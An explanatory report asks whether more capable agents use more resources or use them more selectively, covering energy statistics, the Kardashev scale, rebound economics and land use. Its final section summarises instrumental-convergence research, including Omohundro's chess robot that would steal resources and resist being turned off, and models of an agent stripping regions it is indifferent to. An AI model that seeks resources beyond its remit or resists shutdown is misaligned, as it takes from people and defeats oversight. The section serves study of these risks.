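# Does Greater Intelligence Mean Using More Resources, or Using Them More Selectively?

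## What the question asks, and the quantities behind it

When an agent becomes more capable, whether a person, firm, machine or civilization, it can usually reach more energy, matter and land, and do more with each unit of them. Greater reach lets it take more, but greater efficiency might let it take less, or leave most of what it could reach alone. Economists have encountered the question of how intelligence relates to resource use when studying the fuel use of machines, philosophers when considering the goals a powerful agent might have, and astronomers when searching for civilizations whose energy use would be detectable from Earth.

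In this report, capability means how well an agent or society can achieve its aims across many tasks with a given stock of resources. Resource efficiency is how much of a wanted service it gets per unit of energy, matter or land, and total resource use is how much of these it uses overall. Selective use means taking some resources and leaving others that the agent could also take at a profit or at little cost. For example, a village is selective if it keeps a forest whose timber it could sell, but not if it leaves the forest standing because nobody can get to it.

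### Separating the questions

"Does intelligence use more?" can refer to use per unit of output or to the total. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

total resource use = quantity of service × resources per unit of service

For energy, the service is what people want the energy for, such as light, warmth, movement or computation. Capability can push the two factors in opposite directions. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), world energy demand rose six-fold over 75 years while the world economy grew 14-fold. A unit of economic output therefore took about 43 percent as much energy at the end as at the start. Economists call this relative decoupling, in which resource use grows more slowly than output. These figures show no absolute decoupling, in which resource use falls while output grows, for the world as a whole.

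The amount a capable agent can take also differs from the amount it chooses to take. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2025) plots ten scenarios for humanity 1,000 years from now, comparing each society's energy use with the size of the region from which it could draw resources. In the "Golden Age" scenario, people can draw on the solar system from Venus to Neptune, yet they use 8 × 10²⁰ joules a year, a third more than today's 6 × 10²⁰. Two of the ten societies use less energy than humanity does now, and one uses about 17,000 times as much. The scenarios come from a structured exercise in imagining consistent futures, so they don't indicate how likely each future is, but they do show that a society could, without contradiction, have access to a vast region and still use a modest amount of energy.

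The claim that an agent will use more resources because it can needs a further premise about what the agent wants. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, base that premise on reproduction. They argue that living things multiply until something checks them and that intelligence can remove those checks, so the drive to use more comes from life rather than from intelligence. Philosophers have proposed a different premise, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, including resources.

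An answer that holds for one agent may fail for a population. Wright and colleagues call it a "monocultural fallacy" to apply an explanation that could fit one culture at one time to every culture in a galaxy at all times. They point out that humanity's energy supply can keep rising even if one country declines to increase its own. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) add in *The Search for Technosignatures* that a single civilization with self-copying probes could spread through most of a galaxy, whatever the others did.

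Findings about cities similarly may not apply to civilizations. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, started from the finding that cities' energy consumption grows faster than their population, and conjectured that a planet connected by information technology would behave like one enormous city. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, replied that a pattern among cities need not carry over to a civilization, whose parts can watch one another and learn. Their objection does not dispute the urban data, but it means that extending them to a planet requires further evidence.

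Intelligence is distinct from the technology and wealth that come with it. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) cites the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, whose population does not grow exponentially and whose intelligence is beyond doubt. Human brains also changed little during the 75 years in which energy use rose six-fold, while machines, institutions, incomes and the number of people did change.

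The definition of intelligence can settle this question in advance. For the purposes of their search, Wright and colleagues define intelligent life as life that can overcome local resource limits by applying energy. That makes a link between intelligence and energy use nearly true by definition, though they say explicitly that they do not mean to call other beings unintelligent. The definition of capability above includes the words "given some stock of resources" to avoid the same problem. Without them, an agent would count as more capable just for having more resources.

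### How capability changes resource use

Greater capability lowers the cost of extracting resources. Wright and colleagues observe that technology has kept pushing back apparent limits of farmland, fresh water and energy; desalination, for instance, eases a water shortage but increases demand for power. When extraction becomes cheaper, deposits and fields that were once unprofitable become worth working. In economists' terms, the extensive margin, the boundary between resources worth using and those left alone, moves outward.

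It also gives access to resources that no amount of effort could have reached before. Wright and colleagues estimate that life on Earth captures only around 5 percent of the available solar energy for its metabolism. The share is low because fresh water, phosphorus and nitrogen are scarce in many of the places where the light falls. Irrigation and fertilizer bring them there. Spaceflight would extend access in a similar way, on a far larger scale.

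By contrast, higher resource efficiency lowers resource use, at least at first. An electric vehicle needs less than a third of the energy of its combustion-engine equivalent, according to the Energy Institute's review, and two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, so much more could be saved. But a car that needs less energy per kilometre also makes each kilometre cheaper. If its owner drove three times as far, most or all of the saving would be gone. If the extra driving used more energy than the car saved, efficiency would have raised total use, which economists call backfire.

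Greater capability can also create new wants, for which there is no earlier consumption to reduce. Data centres used about 788 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 2.4 percent of world generation, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. Most of the services they provide did not exist 75 years ago. New energy sources have also added to old ones more than they have replaced them. Solar power grew by 30 percent in 2025, and the world's use of every other source rose as well.

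Foresight and coordination are harder to classify because they can support either growth or restraint. Wong and Bartlett suppose that a society able to model its own course could see a collapse coming and give up growth in time. Jackson and Criado-Perez expect that governments with much the same ability might instead keep growth going where blind growth would have ended, by monitoring trends, learning from past crises and regulating accordingly. A fishing nation with good forecasts can protect its stocks, or it can finance a larger fleet to pursue them. The choice depends on the nation's aims and on whether its rivals will keep an agreement, and better forecasts don't determine either.

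### Two expectations, and a scale for power

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev pictured civilizations as using ever more energy. He assumed their use would grow by 1 percent a year. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) recounts that at this rate humanity would need the Sun's entire output in about 3,200 years and the galaxy's in about 5,800.

In the contrary picture, advanced societies do more with less and stop growing. Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilization, and that slower-growing ones could be just as intelligent and could even settle other worlds. Wong and Bartlett call the deliberate turn from growth to stability a "homeostatic awakening", and see collapse as the alternative.

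Kardashev's own purpose was narrow. He wanted to estimate how much power a distant civilization could put into a radio transmitter, and for this he sorted civilizations into three types. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, gives his figures: 4 × 10¹² watts for Type I, which was his estimate for humanity at the time, 4 × 10²⁶ watts for Type II, the output of the Sun, and 4 × 10³⁷ watts for Type III, the output of a hundred billion Suns. The astronomer Carl Sagan later spaced the types evenly, and his proposal leads to the formula in common use:

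K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. Each step of 1 in K stands for a ten-billion-fold increase in power.

Humanity's K can be calculated from world energy supply, which was 600.3 exajoules, or 6.003 × 10²⁰ joules, in 2025. Dividing by the 3.156 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or 19 terawatts. The base-10 logarithm of the power in watts is 13.28; subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives K = 0.73. Gurovich uses a different data series and finds 20.16 terawatts for 2024, which also gives K = 0.73.

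| Power | Watts | K | Multiple of humanity's power in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev's estimate for humanity, 1964 | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 | 0.2 |
| Humanity, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | 1 |
| Type I in the formula | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | about 530 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | about 9,100 |
| Whole output of the Sun | 3.83 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | about 20 trillion |
| A hundred billion Suns | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.16 | about 2 × 10²⁴ |

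Because the scale is logarithmic, 0.73 looks closer to 1 than it is. "Type I" also has more than one definition. Humanity passed Kardashev's original figure decades ago, but by the formula it would need some 530 times its present power to reach Type I. *Starry Messages* (2010) follows a later definition, in which Type I means power equal to all the sunlight falling on a planet, about 9,000 times humanity's present power or somewhat more.

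How fast humanity is moving along the scale is uncertain. Gurovich fitted the record of energy use from 1965 to 2024 and found that growth of 2.01 percent a year describes it far better than Kardashev's 1 percent. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) likewise gives an average of about 2 percent for the industrial era. At 2 percent a year, humanity's power use would match the Sun's whole output in roughly 1,500 years. But linear growth, with the same number of watts added every year, fits the six decades equally well and would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years to reach that level, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Neither is therefore a very reliable forecast.

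A further limitation bears directly on the question of selective use. K registers power alone, and as Gurovich objects, a civilization that squanders its energy gets the same rating as one that puts the same power to sophisticated use. Gurses proposes to repair this by counting operations, dividing a civilization's power by the energy that each operation costs:

operations per second = power / energy per operation

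On this measure, a ten-fold gain in efficiency counts as much as a ten-fold gain in power. The energy needed for a logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, which counts for more than a whole Kardashev type, while K has risen only from 0.66 to 0.73 since 1964. That comparison overstates the overall gain in efficiency, because computing is a small part of what people use energy for and few other activities have improved at anything like the same rate. The Kardashev scale is still useful for judging how detectable a civilization would be. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, a 2016 review, defends it chiefly as a crude but workable guide for this purpose.

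### The Dyson sphere

The standard image of a Type II civilization is the Dyson sphere, which the physicist Freeman Dyson described in 1960. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) explains that Dyson had in mind a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, together catching most of a star's light, rather than the solid shell of the popular picture. A rigid shell would feel no net gravitational pull from the star inside it, so nothing would keep it centred, and a small disturbance could set it drifting into the star.

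Nearly all the energy that such a swarm captured would eventually become waste heat, which the swarm would have to radiate away. Dyson expected this heat to be detectable in the infrared, at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres, whatever the builders used the energy for. Greater efficiency would not hide it, because a swarm that performed a thousand times as many computations with the same starlight would give off the same amount of heat. The infrared emission from a Dyson sphere would therefore indicate its builders' total energy use. So far, no search has confirmed one.

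### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can settle the question, because each bears on a different part of it. Economic theory gives the conditions under which efficiency raises or lowers total use, but researchers still have to measure whether those conditions hold. Arguments about goals and competition mostly concern agents that nobody has observed, and their conclusions depend on what those agents want. Physics sets upper limits but doesn't show how close to them anyone will choose to get. History records real choices, but only by humans, whose power use equals about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth. Human population, wealth and technology also mostly rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. Experiments can hold some of these factors fixed, but only with small stakes and over short periods. Astronomers can search for civilizations that use far more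 power, but finding none would be consistent with a galaxy of restrained civilizations or one with no others at all.

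## When better technology makes it pay to use more, and when less

How much fuel a more efficient car saves depends on how much further its owner drives as a result. Economists measure such responses with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people demand when the price changes by 1 percent. Written as a positive number, an elasticity of 0.5 means a 1 percent fall in price raises demand by 0.5 percent. Demand is elastic if the number is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

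### From efficiency to total use

Let S be the quantity of a service, such as kilometres driven, and h the resource efficiency. Total resource use is then

R = S / h

If a unit of the resource costs P, a unit of the service costs P / h, so doubling the efficiency halves the price of the service. When demand has a constant elasticity e, people buy

S = A × (P / h)^(−e)

where A reflects the size of the market. As long as P stays the same, S grows in proportion to h^e. Dividing by h gives total use:

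R = constant × h^(e − 1)

Efficiency therefore lowers total use if e is below 1 and raises it if e is above 1. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, derive the same condition. The effect in their title is the part of an expected saving that people lose by using more of the cheaper service:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

A tenfold gain in efficiency leads an engineer to expect a saving of 90 percent. The formula gives these results:

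| Elasticity e | Service used | Resource used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | the same | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much | 340% |

For small efficiency gains, the rebound equals the elasticity. If the elasticity of driving is 0.10, cars that are 10 percent more efficient cut petrol use by about 9 percent, because extra driving offsets a tenth of the saving.

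The elasticity may change over a tenfold gain. *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I* (Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway, 2025) cautions that constant elasticities are usually only approximations, suited to small changes. People also value additional consumption less as they get more of it. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound from better heating to shrink quickly once rooms are warmer than 22°C, and to be larger in poor households, which are further from being as warm as they want. Suppose that e is 1.5 during a first tenfold gain and 0.5 during a second. Resource use roughly triples, then returns to its starting level, so extrapolating from the first gain would wrongly predict endless growth.

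The formula also treats the resource as the only cost of the service, whereas a driver pays for the car and gives up time too. If fuel makes up a fifth of the full cost of a trip, a tenfold gain in fuel efficiency lowers that cost by only 18 percent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5 with respect to the full cost, people would drive about 35 percent more and burn 87 percent less fuel. Backfire is therefore unlikely where the resource is a small part of the cost, unless the same invention also saves labour and equipment.

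### Jevons and the revival of his argument

In *The Coal Question*, the English economist William Stanley Jevons (1865) argued that using fuel more economically raises consumption. He was answering people who expected better engines and furnaces to make Britain's coal last longer. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use with lower consumption, and added, "The very contrary is the truth."

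In his account, when a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron then falls, demand grows, and the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saves. In Scotland, he reported, coal use per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third while total consumption had risen tenfold. If efficiency had been the only cause, those figures would imply an elasticity of around 3. But Scottish ironmakers sold into a much larger market, where they could win customers from other producers, and railways were also raising the demand for iron.

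Jevons also saw that cheaper power creates uses that nobody could afford before. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was hardly used: "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". In 1865 the steam plough was still only close to profitable, and Jevons expected a better engine to make it common on farms and to reduce sailing ships to a minor role. New uses like these can keep demand for a general source of power elastic for a long time, even if demand for each single use levels off. Jevons made an exception for homes, which burned about a third of the coal. He thought most of what households saved would remain for later generations.

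Interest in the argument revived after the oil crises of the 1970s. *Economic implications of mandated efficiency in standards for household appliances* (Khazzoom, 1980) argued that people use better appliances more and buy more of them, so indiscriminate efficiency standards would backfire. *Economic implications of mandated efficiency standards for household appliances* (Besen and Johnson, 1981) replied that a mandate must raise the combined cost of buying and running an appliance. Households would then want less of the service the appliance provides, and each unit of that service would take less energy, so energy use would have to fall.

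Their reply holds for costly mandates but does not address inventions that cut costs. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, distinguish efficiency gains brought about by policy, often at a cost, from a "zero-cost breakthrough" that makes a product more efficient and changes nothing else. Growing capability mostly works through inventions that people adopt because they are cheaper, and Khazzoom's mechanism could still apply to those.

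Brookes (1990), in *Energy Efficiency and The Greenhouse Effect*, made the broader claim that more efficient energy use goes with higher consumption, in total and per person. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, gave this idea its name. The postulate holds that, at fixed real energy prices, efficiency gains raise energy use above what it would have been without them. Saunders found that standard growth theory allows this under fairly reasonable conditions, though he did not claim to have proved the postulate.

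*Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* (2026) defines backfire by comparing demand with what it would have been without the investment. If an investment raises efficiency from 0.5 to 0.7, backfire requires demand for the service to end up more than 40 percent above that level. The six-fold rise in world energy demand over 75 years therefore doesn't prove backfire, even though efficiency improved throughout, because population and incomes would have raised demand anyway.

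### From one service to the whole economy

The extra driving in a more efficient car is a direct rebound, because the driver is using more of the same service. If the driver uses the money saved to buy a flight, the fuel for the flight is an indirect rebound. The economy-wide rebound includes both, plus the effects of changed prices, investment and growth on everyone else's energy use.

One such effect works through the price of energy. When efficient cars reduce the demand for oil, oil gets cheaper, and other people buy more of it. Gillingham and colleagues estimate that this offsets 20 to 30 percent of the expected saving in oil markets. The effect cannot reach 100 percent on its own, because the price stays down only while total demand is lower than before. Combined with other effects, though, it can push the total rebound above 100 percent, which means that energy use rises. Without the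 energy price effect, Heun (2025), in *Part II*, reports a rebound of 52.6 percent for a car and 67.0 percent for an efficient electric lamp. Including it raises the lamp's rebound to 127.9 percent.

Growth is the harder channel to pin down. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, sets out a simple model in which firms combine energy with labour and capital. The rebound depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another as relative prices change, and on energy's share of total costs, s:

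short-run rebound = σ / (1 − s)

When σ is 0.7 and energy makes up a tenth of costs, the rebound is 78 percent in the short run and rises to about 83 percent in the long run as firms add capital. Backfire in the short run requires a σ above 0.9. Some research places σ between 0.6 and 1, so short-run backfire is possible but not certain.

Gillingham and colleagues distrust such models because the results depend so heavily on the assumptions. The same kind of model gives no rebound at all if firms must use energy and other inputs in fixed proportions. They think energy and other inputs mostly complement each other, which would keep the growth effect small. In other models, energy use can fall by even more than engineers expect, for instance because producing energy itself takes a lot of energy. Quantitative estimates also differ. CREDS, a British research centre on energy demand, found a mean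 rebound of 58 percent across 21 modelling studies, while Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, estimated close to 100 percent for the United States.

Sorrell and Dimitropoulos (2007), in *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect*, found no adequate evidence that every cost-effective efficiency gain backfires. They thought backfire more likely for general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines and electric motors in their early years, than for thermal insulation. This is because general-purpose technologies often raise the productivity of labour and capital as well as energy, which lowers the full cost of many services at once. A broad increase in capability has a similar effect, so backfire is more plausible for it than for most single improvements in efficiency.

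### Which sites come into use

So far the resource has been something to buy by the unit. Land, mineral deposits and rivers come as separate sites, and somebody has to decide whether to use each one. Using a site pays when

p × y > c + v

where p is the price of the product, y the yield of the site, c the cost of using it, and v the value of leaving it as it is. The extensive margin runs between the sites that pass this test and those that fail it.

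In a simple example, ten plots of land can each grow 10 tonnes of grain a year. Grain sells at $10 a tonne, so a plot earns $100. Farming the nearest plot costs $15 a year, and the cost rises by $15 with each plot, to $150 for the most remote. Each plot is worth $20 a year to its owner if left wild. The owners farm the five nearest plots. Farming the fifth costs $75 plus the $20 its owner loses by not leaving it wild, and the total of $95 is less than the $100 it earns. For the sixth, the total would be $110.

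Better technology could either cut the cost of farming every plot by two-thirds or double every plot's yield at the old cost. How many plots the owners then farm depends on how the price of grain responds to a larger harvest.

| Plots in use | Demand elasticity 0.5 | Demand elasticity 1.5 | Price fixed at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Farming costs fall by two-thirds | 6 | 9 | 10 |
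| Yields double | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Cheaper farming brings more plots into use in every column, but doubled yields can reduce the number in use. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, three plots now produce 60 tonnes, more than five did before, and the price drops to $6.94. A fourth plot would push the price down to $3.91 and earn $78, too little to cover its $60 of farming costs and the $20 its owner gives up. But if a large outside market holds the price at $10, doubled yields make even the most remote plot worth farming.

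### Borlaug against Jevons

Agricultural economists have the same dispute about real farms. Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose wheat varieties helped start the Green Revolution, held that higher yields spare land because farmers can feed the same number of people from fewer fields. His critics predict a Jevons effect, in which higher yields make farming more profitable and so encourage farmers to clear forest. *Implications of Agricultural Productivity for Global Cropland Use and GHG Emissions* (Hertel, 2012) shows that either side can be right, depending on demand conditions.

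Borlaug assumed a fixed demand for food, meaning an elasticity of zero. Hertel finds that an innovation that raises the productivity of all inputs equally will spare land whenever the demand facing farmers is inelastic. World demand for food tends to be inelastic, and becomes more so as countries grow richer. Biofuels could change this, since demand for them can be quite elastic when oil is expensive.

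A single region faces a different demand from the world as a whole, because it can take sales from its competitors. Hertel gives the elasticity that its farmers face as

regional elasticity = [world demand elasticity + (1 − a) × supply elasticity elsewhere] / a

where a is the region's share of world output. Suppose that world demand has an elasticity of 0.3 and supply elsewhere has one of 0.5. A region with a tenth of world output then faces an elasticity of 7.5. Its farmers will clear more land after a gain in yields, even though the same gain everywhere would have spared land. Local studies of deforestation and global estimates of land saved can therefore both be correct.

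The world total depends on whether the land cleared in the innovating region exceeds the land that farmers elsewhere abandon as prices fall. If both regions respond alike to prices, innovation in one region increases world cropland when

world demand elasticity > (relative yield) × (1 + supply elasticity) − supply elasticity

Relative yield is a region's yield divided by the world average. For a region with average yields, the threshold is 1, as before. Hertel puts yields in sub-Saharan Africa at 60 percent of the world average, which lowers the threshold to 0.4 if the supply elasticity is 0.5. Each tonne grown there uses more land than the tonne it displaces, so moving production there can increase total land use even when world demand is inelastic.

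### Does progress make it pay to transform everything?

Even if costs keep falling, a sufficiently advanced society may not find it worthwhile to use every site within reach. If the cost of farming the ten plots falls to zero, with the original yields and an elasticity of 0.5, all ten are used and earn $25 each, slightly more than the $20 each is worth if left wild. If yields then double, only seven plots stay in use, and at ten times the original yields, only three do.

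With an elasticity of 1.5 the outcome is the opposite. All ten plots stay in use, and as yields rise tenfold, the earnings of each grow from $63 to $136. In general, once every site is in use, the value of one site's output changes with its yield as

value per site = constant × y^(1 − 1/e)

This grows without limit if e stays above 1 and shrinks towards zero if e stays below 1. So the argument that progress makes it pay to transform everything holds only if demand stays elastic however cheap the product becomes, or if new uses never run out. The value of leaving a site alone must also grow more slowly than the value of using it.

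In the preface to his second edition, Jevons wrote that Britain's coal seams would never be "swept clean like a coal-cellar", because deeper coal would grow too expensive first. But that protection is temporary, since better mining technology makes deep coal cheaper to extract. More lasting protection would require that additional coal be worth little or that people place a high value on leaving it in the ground.

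### What a resource is worth if left alone

An intact forest can hold back floods, store carbon and shelter species, and some people value its existence even if they never visit it. *Does intensification slow crop land expansion or encourage deforestation* links part of the concern over scarce farmland to the rising value people place on such services. If richer people care more about wild land, progress raises v as well as lowering c. But with elastic demand and tenfold yields, a plot would stay wild only if it were worth more than $136 a year in that state, almost seven times the original $20. Owners also count only the benefits they receive themselves. If a forest is worth $200 to people downstream and $20 to its owner, who could earn $136 by farming it, the owner will clear it unless the others pay or a law forbids it.

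Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open while something important remains unknown. Suppose that clearing a forest would bring $100 and could not be undone. A survey next year is equally likely to find a plant worth $160 or nothing of value. Never clearing the forest is worth $80 on average, which is less than the $100 from clearing it now. Waiting for the survey is worth $130 on average (ignoring interest), because the owner can keep the forest if the plant is there and clear it if not. Waiting is therefore worth $30 more than clearing at once. This advantage disappears once the survey is done, or if people learn to restore a cleared forest exactly as it was. Greater capability might well lead to both, so option value is a better reason for postponing use than for permanent restraint.

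Expected improvements in technology are also a reason to delay. Mining $100 worth of metal at a cost of $80 brings a profit of $20 today, which would grow to about $26 in five years at 5 percent interest. If the cost will fall to $50 by then, the owner can expect a profit of $50 by waiting. This reasoning fails if a rival can take the deposit first, and it applies only to resources that last until they are used. Coal can stay in the ground until there is a more efficient engine, but a society waiting for better solar collectors loses the sunlight it could have collected in the meantime.

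The theory takes wants as given. An elasticity measures how buyers respond to prices, with their current tastes, incomes and known uses, and economists estimate it from what people have bought at prices they have actually faced. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites estimates for cloud computing that are mostly between 0.5 and 0.94, but these describe today's customers and don't establish what anyone would do if computation were a million times cheaper. An agent whose goals can be met with limited resources would eventually stop responding to lower prices, so its elasticity would fall to zero, while one that always had a use for another unit might respond indefinitely. We can't tell from the economics which kind of agent a more capable one will be.

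## The argument that almost any goal calls for more resources

Economists can infer what people want from what they buy, but nobody has such a record for an agent far more capable than people. If instrumental convergence holds, we could still predict some of the means such an agent will pursue without knowing its final goals (the things it values for their own sake). Energy, matter and land are obvious candidates, since most projects would go better with more of them.

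### Omohundro and Bostrom

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A companion paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro therefore saw efficiency as compatible with taking more resources, since a system that has a use for every joule has reason both to save energy and to acquire more.

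Omohundro begins by claiming that capable systems become rational. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would travel in circles, using time and energy without ending up better off, and others could exploit the inconsistency. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would try to remove such flaws. Omohundro concludes that it would come to maximize expected utility, which means scoring each possible outcome by desirability, weighting the scores by probability, and choosing the action with the highest total.

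He then argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, it would try to steal resources and to stop people from turning it off, because it couldn't play chess while turned off.

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. Bostrom, a philosopher, dislikes calling these "drives" because the word suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would interfere with their other aims. An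 instrumental goal also lasts only as long as it is useful. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has less use for its brain and digests part of it.

Bostrom also considers whether impatience would make an agent stop expanding. Suppose it discounts the future exponentially, so that each year of delay makes a resource worth a fixed percentage less to it. Because nothing travels faster than light, its holdings can grow only at a polynomial rate, for example with the square of the time elapsed, and exponential discounting eventually outweighs any such growth. Resources gained in the distant future are then worth almost nothing to it today. But the costs of gaining them also lie in the distant future, and it discounts those as well. If a probe costs c, brings in resources worth v after L years, and d is the discount factor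 for one year, launching it in year t pays when

d^(t + L) × v > d^t × c

The launch date cancels out, leaving d^L × v > c. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a probe that takes 100 years to produce a return must yield about 130 times what the agent put into it, whether the agent launches it today or in a million years. Discounting can therefore rule out slow projects, but it doesn't set a date after which expansion stops being worthwhile.

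Bostrom lists reasons a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped: it may have no use for the technology, developing it may take too many resources, one of its final values may forbid it, the technology may threaten its internal stability, or it may have made a binding commitment. Any of these could also be a reason to leave a planet alone.

### Taking from a region the agent does not care about

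Some critics of the argument, including the physicist Frank Tipler, have replied that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to examine such claims. The model's universe consists of separate regions. The agent can use resources in any region, and some of its actions produce new resources that it can use elsewhere. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state, and it always follows the best strategy available. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility.

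The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a course of action that pays back whatever resources it uses and yields some extra, as solar panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any additional resources, and U what it can get from them with the resources that a cheap lunch provides. If the agent is indifferent to the region where the cheap lunch is available, and U is greater than u, every optimal strategy takes something from that region. If the agent does care about the region, but its state can change the agent's utility by at most D, the same holds when

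U > u + D

The theorem proves only that the agent takes something. To show when it would take everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world made of bits. Burning a bit of either value destroys it and releases one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose that region A has four bits, to which the agent is indifferent, and region B has four 0s, which it wants to be 1s. Without touching A, it could burn two bits in B to flip the other two, for a score of 2. By burning all of A it can flip all of B and score 4, so it burns all of A. But if B starts with two 1s and two 0s, the agent needs only two units of energy, and burning the rest of A or leaving it intact would be equally good. The proof that the agent strips a region almost bare assumes that there are enough 0s elsewhere to use up the energy. The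 agent takes everything because it always has a use for more, so this assumption plays the same role as elastic demand in economics.

An agent that cares about a region won't necessarily preserve it. An agent that values 1s in A would turn the 0s there into 1s, or use them up to make 1s somewhere it values more. Either outcome would be bad for anyone living in A who wanted the bits left as they were.

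Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer Tipler that an agent doesn't have to choose between Earth and the asteroids, because it can take both. Anyone who claims it would spare Earth has to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. They find that implausible, since each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. By these figures, burning all the living matter on land would bring a one-off gain equal to about ten days of sunlight there. That gain might well exceed the resources needed to burn it, but for an agent that already had the output of a star, even a weak reason to refrain could outweigh the gain.

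### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems with rewards, to study the question. In its model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, where later rewards may count for less than earlier ones.

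"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that most reward functions favour the action that leaves more options open, provided those options include a copy of the ones the other action leaves open. "Most" is defined by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. At least as many of these reassignments favour the action with more options as favour the other action.

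Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to room A, which has no way out. The right door leads to a hall from which the agent can enter room B, C or D and stay there. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and the four rooms are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to it in some order. Room A is the best room in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the agent should go right in the other 18. If each room's value is instead a random number between 0 and 1, room A is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the other three is worth 0.75. Turner and colleagues base their measure of power on averages like these, which describe how well an agent could do from a given position across many possible goals.

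But after going right, the agent enters only one of the three rooms it had reason to want access to. Keeping options open can even favour leaving things as they are. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies for a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer possibilities. The economic case for waiting to clear a forest rests on much the same reasoning.

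Their proof therefore falls well short of showing that optimal agents use everything they can reach. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also show that gaining power can be a waste of time. In one of their environments, one state leads to three final states, while another leads to only two of them, but more directly. The first state gives an agent more power, but it is the right choice only for agents that most prefer the final state that can't be reached from the other. If rewards are random, that is a third of agents.

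Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, generalized these results to agents that maximize expected utility in any finite sequence of choices. If one choice offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to take it. If a choice widens the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might, practically every agent will take it and accept some risk to get it. Tarsney admits that treating resources as useful for every end involves "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it is often impossible to rank them by power without knowing the agent's goals. He expects the prediction to be more reliable for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Resource-seeking would then be easier to predict in an agent that could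 take over a planet than in one choosing between two jobs.

### Can a mixed set of goals be satisfied?

An agent might also have goals that limited resources would fulfil. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, give the example of oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air to breathe don't stockpile oxygen canisters. People also want wealth, pleasant experiences and a better world, though, which are harder to satisfy. If an agent has even one want that can't be satisfied, its wants as a whole can't be satisfied.

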